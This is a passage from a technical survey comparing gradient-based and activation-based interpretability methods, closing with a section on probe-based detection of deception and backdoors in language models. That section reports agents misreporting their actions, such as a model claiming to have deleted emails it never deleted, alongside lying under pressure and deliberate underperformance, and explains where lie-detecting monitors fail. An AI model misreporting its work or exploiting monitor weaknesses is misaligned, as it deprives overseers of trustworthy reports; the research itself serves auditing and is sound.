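For texts of 1,024 tokens and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two tables of token similarities together hold about 2 million numbers, while each gradient holds nearly 17 million.

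Averaging the activations of each text and taking the dot product of the averages gives a simpler sum:

$$\bar a\cdot\bar a' = \frac{1}{TT'}\sum_{t,\,t'} a_t\cdot a'_{t'}.$$

Here T and T′ are the lengths of the two texts. Comparing average activations counts every pair of tokens equally, whereas comparing gradients weights each pair by how similar their prediction errors are. One badly predicted token can therefore dominate a gradient comparison but has little effect on an average over 1,000 activations.

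Of the two factors, only the error at a token depends on the text that follows it, because attention carries information from each position to later ones, where it affects their losses.

Summing gradients over tokens loses information. If two positions in a text have the same activation and opposite errors, their contributions to the gradient cancel. For networks that share weights across positions, Charpiat and colleagues therefore conclude that similar gradients imply similar weighted averages of the first layer's activations, but not similar activations at each position.

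The embedding layer, which stores one vector per vocabulary token, is an extreme case. Its input is effectively a list of zeros with a single one, so the activation similarity of two tokens is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. The gradient product therefore equals the error product when the tokens match and is zero when they differ, as *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) points out. An attribution score that includes this layer partly measures shared vocabulary.

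### Alike in activation, opposed in gradient

Logistic regression is a single linear layer with one output. It predicts $p = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot a})$ for a label y that is 0 or 1. Its error is p − y and its gradient is (p − y)a. Take two examples and the weights w ≈ (−0.46, 1.33):

| Example | Activation | Label | Prediction | Error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | (−0.1, −0.2) |
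| B | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 0.6) |

The activations have a dot product of 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. The product of the errors is −0.06, so the dot product of the gradients is 4 × (−0.06) = −0.24, and their cosine is −0.8. A map based on activations would place A and B close together, while a gradient method would classify B as an opponent of A.

Both descriptions are correct. A training step of size 0.1 on B lowers the prediction for A from 0.9 to about 0.876. This raises the loss on A by 0.027, close to the first-order estimate of 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024. The loss rises because the model represents A and B similarly but their labels differ.

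If the prediction for A rises to 0.999 and everything else in the table stays the same, the error shrinks to −0.001, the gradient to (−0.001, −0.002) and the gradient product to −0.0024, a hundredth of its former size. The activation similarity is still 0.8. In the same way, a document that a model predicts almost perfectly can drop out of a ranking by gradient dot product, however closely its activations match the query's.

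Dividing the gradients by their lengths restores the cosine of −0.8 but discards their size, which is useful information: A's gradient is so small that another training step on A would hardly move the weights. Another remedy is to differentiate the raw score w·a instead of the loss. The gradient is then a, so the similarity returns to 0.8 and depends on neither the label nor the fit.

In deeper networks, differentiating the output does not reduce to comparing activations. Charpiat and colleagues show that, without shared weights, the similarity of output gradients is

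$$\sum_i \lambda_i(x,x')\,a_i(x)\,a_i(x').$$

The sum covers all the activations in the network, including a constant 1 for the bias terms. The weight $\lambda_i$ depends on how strongly the neurons that receive activation i affect the output on each of the two inputs. Ordinary activation similarity fixes these weights in advance, for example at 1 for the chosen layer and 0 for the rest.

A language model's output error is the vector of predicted probabilities over its vocabulary, with 1 subtracted at the actual token. In the earlier bridge example, the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.6 and "1951" a probability of 0.01. The error entries for these two tokens are −0.4 and 0.01 when the target is "1932", and 0.6 and −0.99 when it is "1951". If the remaining probability is spread over many tokens, the dot product of the two error vectors is about −0.25. The true and false sentences therefore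 have opposed output-layer gradients at "in", although their activations there are identical.

Two unrelated questions with the same one-token answer always have a positive error product in the output layer, which fits Kim and colleagues' results on answer format.

Some methods combine activations and errors by adding instead. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) joins the activation at the last prompt token to the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first reply token, then takes the cosine between the joined vectors. For A and B, the cosine is 0.72, because the activations are much longer than the activation gradients and dominate the result. This kind of method can still find a well-fitted example, but it can also give a high score to one that pushes the model the opposite way.

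### From influence to a probe score

Suppose an auditor wants the training examples that taught a model to flatter its users. Influence functions normally need a particular reply as the query, and that reply has a topic and wording of its own. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the reply with the activation along a direction v, which can come from a probe or an SAE feature. For a query x, write this as $c(x) = v\cdot h_\ell(x)$. The rate at which it rises when training example z gets more weight is approximately

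$$I_v(z) = -\nabla c(x)^{\top}H^{-1}g(z).$$

Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign in their version. With the minus sign included, a positive score means the example promotes the concept, and the later steps keep the right direction.

Their first simplification replaces H with the identity matrix, which discards the correction for the rest of the training data. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activation at layer ℓ with respect to the weights. The chain rule then gives

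$$I_v(z) \approx -v^{\top}M\,\nabla_h L(z), \qquad M = J_x J_z^{\top}.$$

Here $\nabla_h L(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. M measures how much a weight change that moves the activation on z also moves it on x. Weights after layer ℓ do not contribute to M because they cannot affect the concept's activation at layer ℓ.

The next simplification sets M to the identity as well, leaving

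$$-v\cdot\nabla_h L(z).$$

The expression no longer contains the query. If the activation at layer ℓ were simply Wa and only W could change, M would be the identity times $a_x\cdot a_z$, and this step would discard only the activation-similarity factor. The remaining score is positive when moving the activation along v would lower the loss on the training example.

Kowal and colleagues then replace the negative gradient with a difference between two activations. For a training prompt q with answer r, let r′ be the answer that the model would give by itself. The result is a score called Projection Difference:

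$$v\cdot\big[h_\ell(q,r) - h_\ell(q,r')\big].$$

This step is more an analogy than a derivation. The gradient gives the direction that lowers the loss fastest, while the difference comes from two texts that may also differ in length and topic. The score no longer depends on the layers after ℓ, so it can be high even if moving along v would not change the loss.

The final simplification, Vector Filter, drops the model's own answer and keeps only $v\cdot h_\ell(q,r)$, which is an ordinary probe score without the constant. It no longer shows whether training would change anything. Suppose one training answer scores 5 along $v$ and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 4.8, while for a second prompt the two scores are 2 and −1. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, although the model already answers that prompt in much the same way. Projection Difference ranks the second higher,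 by 3 to 0.2.

Each simplification reduces computing time. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference took 142 and Vector Filter took 57, but the faster scores were less reliable when the training data differed greatly from the test prompts. The algebra shows what a probe score has in common with influence but gives no bound on the error, so experiments are needed to determine whether a probe can replace an influence calculation.

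### Changing weights and patching outputs

Changing a linear layer's weights from W to W + Δ changes its output from Wa to Wa + Δa. Adding Δa to the original output would have the same effect. If the change comes from a training step of size η on example z, then $\Delta = -\eta\,\delta_z a_z^{\top}$, and the output on another input shifts by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,(a_z\cdot a)\,\delta_z .$$

The step therefore moves the layer's output along the same line for every input. The distance depends on how similar the input's activation is to the training example's, and a negative similarity reverses the direction.

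*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) states the general result for an attention head or an MLP. If one changes the component's weights, records its new outputs on an input, and patches those outputs into the original model, the patched model makes exactly the same predictions as the model with changed weights. This is because every later component gets the same inputs and applies the same function. The result holds for changes of any size, but the patch must cover every position in the text. If several components change together, one must record their outputs with all the changes in place.

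When researchers sample the weights of a single head to compute a susceptibility, each sample is equivalent to one patch of that head's output. But not every patch is equivalent to a weight change, because a single weight change has to produce the right patch on all inputs at once. Suppose a linear layer without a bias term receives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A patch could add the same nonzero vector b to all three outputs. No weight change could do this, since adding b to the first two outputs would add 2b to the third.

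Computing an exact patch also requires the changed weights, so it doesn't make changing a model easier. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) instead uses a first-order version of the equivalence to decide where in the network to train activation interventions. Training interventions after each transformer block came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. According to the paper, the equivalence may break down for large changes.

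### Information that is present but unused

A probe can find information that the model does not use. Gradients leave out this information only for some weights. If later layers ignore one of a layer's outputs, the error for that output is zero, and so are the gradients of the weights that produce it. But weights that could start using the information may still have gradients that depend on it.

For example, a logistic regression with weights (1, 0) ignores the second entry of the activation. It predicts 0.73 for both (1, 3) and (1, −3). If both inputs have the label 1, both errors are −0.27, but the dot product of the activations is 1 − 9 = −8 and the dot product of the gradients is about −0.58. A training step on the first input would make the model start using the second entry and lower its prediction for the second input. So this gradient reflects information that the model doesn't currently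 use but could learn to use.

Charpiat and colleagues prove a more limited guarantee for networks without shared weights. If two inputs have identical output gradients, they also have identical "useful" activations, which are those where a small change would affect the output. The theorem allows the other activations to differ, and a probe might detect that difference.

The local learning coefficient, which counts how many directions in weight space the loss constrains, can also miss features that are decodable from the activations. Ji and colleagues note that such features may not constrain the output, so they need not contribute to the coefficient.

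### Quantities that depend on coordinates

The activation cosine and the gradient product both depend on the coordinates a network uses, not only on the function it computes. Suppose an earlier layer produces the activations of A and B. If we multiply the first entry of each by 10 and divide the corresponding weight in the logistic regression by 10, every prediction stays the same, but the activations become (10, 2) and (20, 1). Their cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.99, and the gradient product goes from −0.24 to −12.12.

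The table shows which quantities are unchanged by a rotation of the activations and which are unchanged by a rescaling like this one, provided the weights change to compensate.

| Quantity | Survives rotation | Survives rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Activation cosine | Yes | No |
| Score of a logistic probe retrained without a penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient dot product or cosine | Yes | No |
| Influence with the exact inverse curvature | Yes | Yes |
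| Influence with damping | Yes | No |
| Local learning coefficient | Yes | Yes |
| Loss kernel with a fixed localization strength | Yes | No |
| Effect of scaling a component's output | Yes | Yes |

Rescaling leaves exact influence unchanged because the curvature changes along with the gradients. If rescaling turns each gradient $g$ into $Sg$, it turns the curvature $H$ into $SHS^{\top}$, and the factors of $S$ cancel in $g^{\top}H^{-1}g'$. Damping makes influence depend on the scaling, because it adds the same number to the curvature in every direction, however much each direction has been stretched. The localized posterior also depends on the scaling, because it penalizes distance from the trained weights, which rescaling changes. Replacing $a\cdot a'$ with $a^{\top}A^{-1}a'$, as K-FAC does, makes activation similarity unaffected by rescaling.

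The training algorithm also depends on coordinates. The gradient dot product describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. With $v_{ji}$ for the running average of the squared gradient, and leaving out momentum, the product for one layer becomes approximately

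$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{\delta_j a_i\,\delta'_j a'_i}{\sqrt{v_{ji}}}.$$

In general, this no longer splits into an activation part and an error part.

In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained models with plain gradient descent and with Adam to estimate each training example's Data Shapley value, which is its average contribution to performance when added to different subsets of the data. The values from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.058, though noise in the estimates could account for part of the disagreement. Earlier, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* used the plain dot product for a model trained with a version of Adam and reported that it worked well in practice. The wrong update rule can therefore still produce a useful ranking, but an auditor who knows which optimizer the developer used should include its scaling in the calculation.

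## How far the two representations agree when measured

The algebra shows that two inputs can have similar activations and opposed gradients, but not how often this happens in a trained language model. Researchers have tested whether the two representations agree on directions in activation space, groups of tokens, rankings of training documents and parts of a network. The two may agree closely on one of these but not on the others.

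### An early test on SAE features

Banuel Dabbah and Boag (2024), in *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, tested whether loss geometry can be used to distinguish the directions an SAE finds from random ones. They compared 500 SAE features from layer 9 of GPT-2 small with 500 random directions in the same layer. For each direction, they defined a loss as the squared change in the activation along it when the weights change, ignoring activations below a threshold. They then estimated the local learning coefficient of this loss, which is higher when more directions in weight space affect the activation.

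The estimates averaged 60.7 for the SAE features and 21.9 for the random directions. A single cut-off misclassified about 4 of the 1,000 directions.

A simpler test on activations did almost as well. For each direction, Banuel Dabbah and Boag took the 16 inputs where the activation along it was strongest, replaced that activation with its average, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The best cut-off on this measure misclassified about 10 directions. The learning coefficient in this experiment depends on the weights that produce the activation, while the effect on predictions depends on the layers that use it. The two measures therefore don't have to agree, and among SAE features their correlation was 0.47.

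Random directions are a weak control, though, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A commenter on the post suggested comparing SAE features with combinations of several features instead. The choice of control can change the conclusion. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim) used a better baseline than random directions, and SAE reconstruction errors then no longer seemed to disturb the model's predictions unusually strongly.

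*Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* describes a stricter test, which compares the model's sensitivity to one candidate direction with its sensitivity to a mixture of two. The results indicate that networks respond differently to SAE directions than to mixtures of them, which supports the SAE features. But the test perturbs activations, so it doesn't show whether the learning coefficient would also pass with stricter controls.

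### Token clusters and SAE features

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared groups of inputs. They sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 collections of text, including code, patents, court opinions and mathematics problems. For all 780,000 tokens, they computed susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. This gave each token a vector of 32 numbers, one for each part of the network whose response they measured.

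They also gave a theoretical reason to expect clusters. One can break the table of next-token probabilities in real text into patterns, which they call modes. For example, a full stop may come before a capitalized word or a line break, and one mode captures the contrast between the two. The susceptibility vector of token y in context x is then

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

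The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how strongly a pair of modes accounts for y following x, and depends only on the data. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero. Tokens should therefore have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, or if they differ only in a pattern the model has not learned.

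To find clusters, Gordon and colleagues first removed the variation common to all tokens, which would otherwise have dominated the distances. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours heavier links. The conductance of a set S of tokens measures how poorly separated it is from the rest:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\big(\mathrm{vol}(S),\,\mathrm{vol}(\bar S)\big)}.$$

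Here $w(S,\bar S)$ is the total weight of the links that leave S, and vol(S) is the sum of the link weights of each token in S. If S is the smaller side, with vol(S) = 1,000 and $w(S,\bar S)$ = 100, its conductance is 0.1. A random set has a conductance close to 1.

The algorithm starts from a random token and takes a random walk along the links, with a small chance of returning to the start at each step. It ranks tokens by how often the walk visits them and cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest. It rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens, and groups that include nearly everything the walk reached, because these are usually part of a dense mass in the middle. Then it sets aside the tokens it has dealt with and starts again.

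This produced 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens. Together they held at most about 498,000 of the 780,000 tokens, so at least a third of the tokens belonged to no cluster. The clusters often grouped tokens by function. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks used for emphasis, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

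### What counted as a match

Nobody had published SAEs for Pythia-14M, so Gordon and colleagues used SAEs from layers 2 to 4 of the larger Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. They sampled up to 30 tokens from each cluster and ran Pythia-70M on the surrounding text, about 60 tokens at a time. A feature counted as active on a token if its activation was at least 0.1 and reached the 90th percentile of its activations in that stretch of text. It matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens.

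By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature. One cluster contained opening parentheses after function names in algebra problems. Its matching feature was active on 93.3% of the tokens sampled from that cluster, compared with 4.3% of tokens from 20 other clusters chosen at random. For most matches, the rate in other clusters was below 5%.

A feature much broader than the cluster could easily pass the test for a low background rate. Suppose the feature responds to every opening parenthesis, and one of the 20 other clusters also consists of parentheses. That cluster supplies at most 30 of the 600 tokens, so it would raise the background rate by at most five percentage points. Many of the clusters contain only one token, so a useful baseline would be the number of matches produced by grouping occurrences of the same token.

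The 50.8% is also a share of clusters, not of SAE features. The three SAEs had 98,304 features between them, so even if every match involved a different feature, fewer than 0.3% of the features would match a cluster. Some features may never be active, and others may respond to patterns too rare to form a cluster in this sample. But an auditor who wants to know whether loss geometry can replace an SAE needs to test the reverse direction, by taking the tokens that activate a feature and checking whether their susceptibilities are similar.

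Unmatched clusters are hard to interpret too. Some may lack a match only because the SAEs came from another model. Others may lack one because a token belongs to at most one cluster, whereas an SAE usually describes it with several features. For example, the word "will" in a court opinion might activate one feature for future tense and another for legal language. A cluster of such words might have no single matching feature, even though the two features together describe it well. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate.

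### Fewer clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues repeated the clustering on five larger models from the same family.

| Parameters | Numbers per token | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 32 | 510 |
| 31 million | 56 | 358 |
| 70 million | 56 | 254 |
| 160 million | 158 | 311 |
| 410 million | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 410 | 249 |

The larger models probably hadn't learned fewer patterns, because the 510 clusters from the smallest model still had conductances well below 1 when the researchers used susceptibilities from the larger ones. The researchers suggest other possible explanations: sampling is harder with more weights, distances are noisier in longer vectors, and clusters are less distinct in a model that responds to more patterns. Even so, the method found less in the larger models, where an auditor would expect to find more. The comparison with SAEs covers only the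 clusters from the smallest model.

A control experiment suggests that the loss contributes to the clusters. When Gordon and colleagues moved the weights with plain Gaussian noise, without favouring low training loss, they found 288 clusters, which were smaller and less varied. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer had separate clusters.

### Rankings by gradients and by hidden states

For tracing behaviour to training data, agreement between document rankings matters more than agreement between clusters. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods from four families. Four methods used loss gradients, one of them with a curvature correction. Three used the model's internal states: the final layer's activation at the last token, the average over all tokens, and a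 summary of attention patterns. Two used separate text-embedding models, and three used word overlap.

They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they applied the methods to 1,000 random documents and measured agreement in three ways.

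One measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the representations themselves. For each representation, subtract the average vector and make a table of the dot products between all pairs of documents. If the two tables are K and L, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}L_{ab}^2}}.$$

The measure of agreement is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It can compare gradients with millions of entries to activations with thousands, and rotating either representation does not change it.

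Two representations can have a fairly high CKA even when one of them contains no information about a property that an auditor cares about. Suppose there are four questions, one true-or-false and one multiple-choice about bridges, and one of each about presidents. If gradients separate the questions only by format, an extreme version of what Kim and colleagues found, and activations separate them only by topic, the CKA is 0. If the activations instead represent topic and format equally strongly, the CKA rises to 0.71, although the gradients still contain no information about topic.

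The second measure is the rank correlation between two methods' scores for all the documents, averaged over queries. The third, which Schoenegger and Roth call cross-method predictability, uses random pairs of documents. A logistic regression takes the difference between one method's scores for the two documents and predicts which one the other method ranks higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

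### High agreement within families, low agreement between them

Measured by CKA, the gradient methods were similar to one another, and so were the two embedding models, but gradients had little similarity to averaged hidden states. Predictability was consistently above 0.75 only for methods in the same family. Between families, it exceeded 0.65 only when one method used word overlap and the other an embedding model, so it never exceeded 0.65 between gradients and hidden states. The methods grouped in largely the same way across all the models and datasets.

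Rank correlations were lower, even within families. The plain gradients and the curvature-corrected ones had high CKA and high predictability but an average rank correlation near zero. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that two methods can agree on which of two documents matters more while disagreeing on the full ranking.

A different explanation seems more likely. The regression has only one input, so it can do little more than copy the first method's order or reverse it. For each query, its accuracy should therefore be about

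$$\frac{1+|\tau|}{2},$$

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation: the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The formula ignores the sign of τ, but the average rank correlation does not. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two orders were similar for some queries and roughly reversed for others. An auditor could not treat those two rankings as interchangeable.

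### Why benchmark scores can still be similar

Earlier studies found that methods from different families often do about equally well on benchmarks. The low agreement is consistent with this, because a benchmark usually measures whether a method finds a few relevant documents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 documents are relevant, and two methods both put those 10 at the top but order the other 990 in unrelated ways. Both get a perfect score, yet their expected rank correlation is 0.03.

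Two methods can also succeed on different queries, or find different documents that are equally useful. Schoenegger and Roth inspected the five nearest documents under several methods. In the fact-tracing case where gradients and final-layer activations overlapped least, all but one of the documents the two methods retrieved still had the same type of content as the query. The difference was more substantial in a mathematics case, where the nearest documents by gradient broke the problem into parts, as the query did, but the nearest by final-layer activation did not.

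An auditor might want to shortlist documents with a method that needs little compute before calculating influence scores, which need much more. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing a shortlisting method from the same family as the influence scores. A shortlist based on hidden states may leave out documents that would have ranked near the top by gradients.

The study covers only fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, so gradients for the whole model could behave differently. It also measures agreement without checking which documents influenced the model, so low agreement shows that the methods aren't interchangeable but doesn't show which is right.

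### Loss geometry and the role of components

Ji and colleagues studied all 144 attention heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B at 154 points during its training, and compared loss geometry with experiments on activations. Because they described parts of the network instead of inputs, their results don't show whether two prompts that are similar in one representation are similar in the other.

The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The correct method is to keep a list of the brackets still open and close the most recent one. Because this method is known, the researchers could identify 26 components involved in the task by intervening on activations, without using loss geometry. When they removed the information about open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random information of the same dimension left accuracy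 between 58.4% and 62.6%.

To measure the geometry of a component, they moved its weights in random directions by a small fraction r of their typical size. If $K_c$ is the resulting change in the model's predictions, its average is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[K_c] \approx r^2 A_c, \qquad A_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,F_c,$$

where $F_c$ is the component's Fisher information matrix and its trace, tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. They measured the component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording how much the predictions changed.

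The two measures tended to rise and fall together. The median rank correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components.

Most of this agreement came from a trend common to the whole model. The correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median over all components, and 0.26 when they replaced it with the effect of another component chosen at random. The geometry is therefore much better evidence of when components in general become important than of which component does.

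At the end of training, $A_c$ was nearly interchangeable with the estimated learning coefficient, which ranked the components much as their causal effects did (a correlation of 0.64). On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, though only 177 positions were available, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. Scaling the weight changes differently raised the two correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. Like other quantities that depend on coordinates, the agreement depends partly on which changes to two weights are treated as equally large.

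Another geometric measure, the curvature of the loss as a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, agreed much better. It correlated at 0.97 with the component's causal effect, and this relationship was mostly specific to the component. The agreement is less surprising because shrinking an output slightly and removing it altogether are versions of the same intervention.

Both approaches can miss components that do the same job. For the eight heads in the first layer, the sum of the individual geometric measures tracked the sum of the individual causal effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). An auditor who tests heads one at a time with either method may therefore find that none seems to matter much.

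### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues avoided SGLD for their main measurements because it moved the weights too far. They defined a region in which the model's predictions, loss and accuracy stay almost the same, then ran SGLD with settings from its standard software. Across these settings, the median chain ended at a distance from the trained weights of about three to seven times the weights' typical size, and no chain ended inside the region.

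Their earlier settings, with weaker localization, had a similar problem. When all the weights of the fully trained model varied, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give. Models sampled this way have almost stopped working, so they reveal little about the trained one.

Stronger localization did not solve the problem. Keeping each weight within about 5% of its typical size required a γ of around 700,000. At that value, the penalty for moving the weights almost completely outweighed the loss, so the samples reflected the penalty instead of the model. Ji and colleagues therefore drew small random changes to the weights directly and checked that the predictions stayed the same.

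Although the SGLD samples were far from each checkpoint's weights, the estimates had a median partial correlation of 0.46 over training with the accuracy of a linear probe for the distance to the last open bracket. None of the local measures tracked the probe's accuracy. But changes in the SGLD estimates and in probe accuracy between adjacent checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02, so the estimates did not show when the model learned to represent the distance.

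The studies of susceptibilities and loss kernels used values of γ from 300 to 50,000, with different models and sometimes different samplers, so their weights may not have moved as far. The control with plain noise also suggests that the loss did affect the clusters in Pythia-14M, but it doesn't show that the sampled models still behaved like the original. Auditors should check how much the loss and the predictions change at the sampled weights before interpreting the results.

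### What agreement would prove

Two methods can agree because they both reflect the text. Web pages contain opening and closing tags whatever a model has learned, and a program that only counts words could find many of the same groups. Showing that agreement reveals something about the model would require comparing it with the agreement obtained from text statistics alone and from a network with random weights.

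Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods make different mistakes. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, and that two detectors each catch 80% of the lies and wrongly flag 1% of the honest replies. With either detector alone, about 7% of the flagged replies are lies. If their errors are independent, both detectors flag about 64 lies and 10 honest replies, so 86% of the replies they both flag are lies. If both respond to the same irrelevant property, such as the length of a reply, they may flag the same honest replies, in which case the second detector adds nothing.

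If gradients and hidden states are each informative on their own, their low agreement is a reason to try combining them. It could also mean that one of them is mostly noise for the task. Comparing them with each other can't show which explanation is right, so auditors need cases where they know the answer, such as models with deliberately implanted behaviours, or the results of removing training examples and retraining.

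## Detecting deception and backdoors

An auditor may want to know whether a particular answer is a lie, or whether training has left a problem that most answers do not show. That problem could be a hidden objective, which the model pursues without disclosing it, or a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Activation probes are the usual internal method for judging single answers. The strongest results for loss geometry concern backdoors.

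### Probes trained on instructed lies

Much of the work from 2026 builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They paired simple factual statements with two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The model processed each statement as its own reply under both prompts, and the researchers trained a logistic regression probe to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens, so a statement might break off at "The blue whale is the". The probe therefore had to learn how an instruction to deceive affects the activations, not whether the statement was true.

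*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on quite different lies, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe was originally reported to catch at least 96% of lies, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest replies. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all replies, although the probe classifies a reply by the average score of its tokens. With the threshold set correctly, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test. The mistake does not affect the AUROCs, which need no threshold.

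### High AUROC, low catch rate

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can detect misleading reports from AI agents. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, and added pressures such as a usage limit or a conflicting instruction. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota without deleting any emails, but reported that it had deleted all those requested. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and labelled three kinds of deception: false claims, omissions and evasive wording.

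The probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. Its catch rate depended heavily on the threshold.

| Honest turns flagged | Runs with false claims caught (of 37) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% |
| 5% | 100% |

AUROC averages the catch rate over all possible false-alarm rates, so it is a poor measure of performance at the lowest ones. In this case, a few honest turns scored higher than most of the false claims. A detector for all three kinds of deception had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught 35.9% of cases at the 2% threshold.

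The false-alarm rates are also less strict than they look, because they are per turn while the catch rates are per run. The runs averaged 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about 28% of honest runs of that length would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower this figure, but an auditor who reviews whole runs should still set the threshold by the per-run false-alarm rate.

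Zhang and colleagues fed the agents' transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations rather than the agents' own. This method can monitor a model whose activations are unavailable. But GLM received only the transcripts, so the probes are closer to text classifiers and cannot reveal anything that Gemini represented internally but left out of the text.

### Why probes fail on new kinds of deception

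Natarajan and colleagues applied the Goldowsky-Dill probe to Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets of lies and honest replies. Its average AUROC was 0.689. On a dataset in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie. When they trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained information that separated lies from honest replies, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction for detecting it.

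Across 2,000 probes trained with different prompts, statements, layers and choices of tokens, the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer only 2.7%. The researchers then wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The single probe that did best on validation data averaged 0.721 on the ten datasets. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the probes by their test results. Picking probes this way also requires the auditor to know what kind of lie to expect.

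A single direction may not be enough to represent deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognize deceptive arguments, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. They found about 20 useful directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. Some of these may represent things that merely accompany deception in that dataset, such as a style of argument.

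Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to separate the directions that carry over to new lies from those that do not. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing lies and tested them on other kinds. They first found the 100 directions $p_k$ in which the role-playing activations varied most, then restricted the probe to a subset S of them:

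$$s(x) = c + \sum_{k\in S} u_k\,\big(p_k\cdot h(x)\big).$$

The weights $u_k$ and the constant c always came from the role-playing data. Only the choice of S changed.

| Directions used by the probe | AUROC, insider trading reports | AUROC, deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 directions chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 directions chosen with labelled examples of the new lies | 0.929 | 0.832 |

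The last row shows that a small set of directions would have worked, but finding it required labelled examples of the lies the auditor wants to detect. The directions in the middle row were chosen without such examples. A language model compared the role-playing replies with the highest and lowest values along each direction, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to apply in other settings. This closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows for insider trading, but only 25% for deliberate underperformance. Choosing the directions that the original probe weighted most did not help, which suggests that the probe relied on features specific to role-playing.

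Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset, and they did not test whether the chosen directions affect the model's behaviour. The directions may not affect it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that directions useful for detecting deception can differ from those useful for controlling it.

### More data and larger probes

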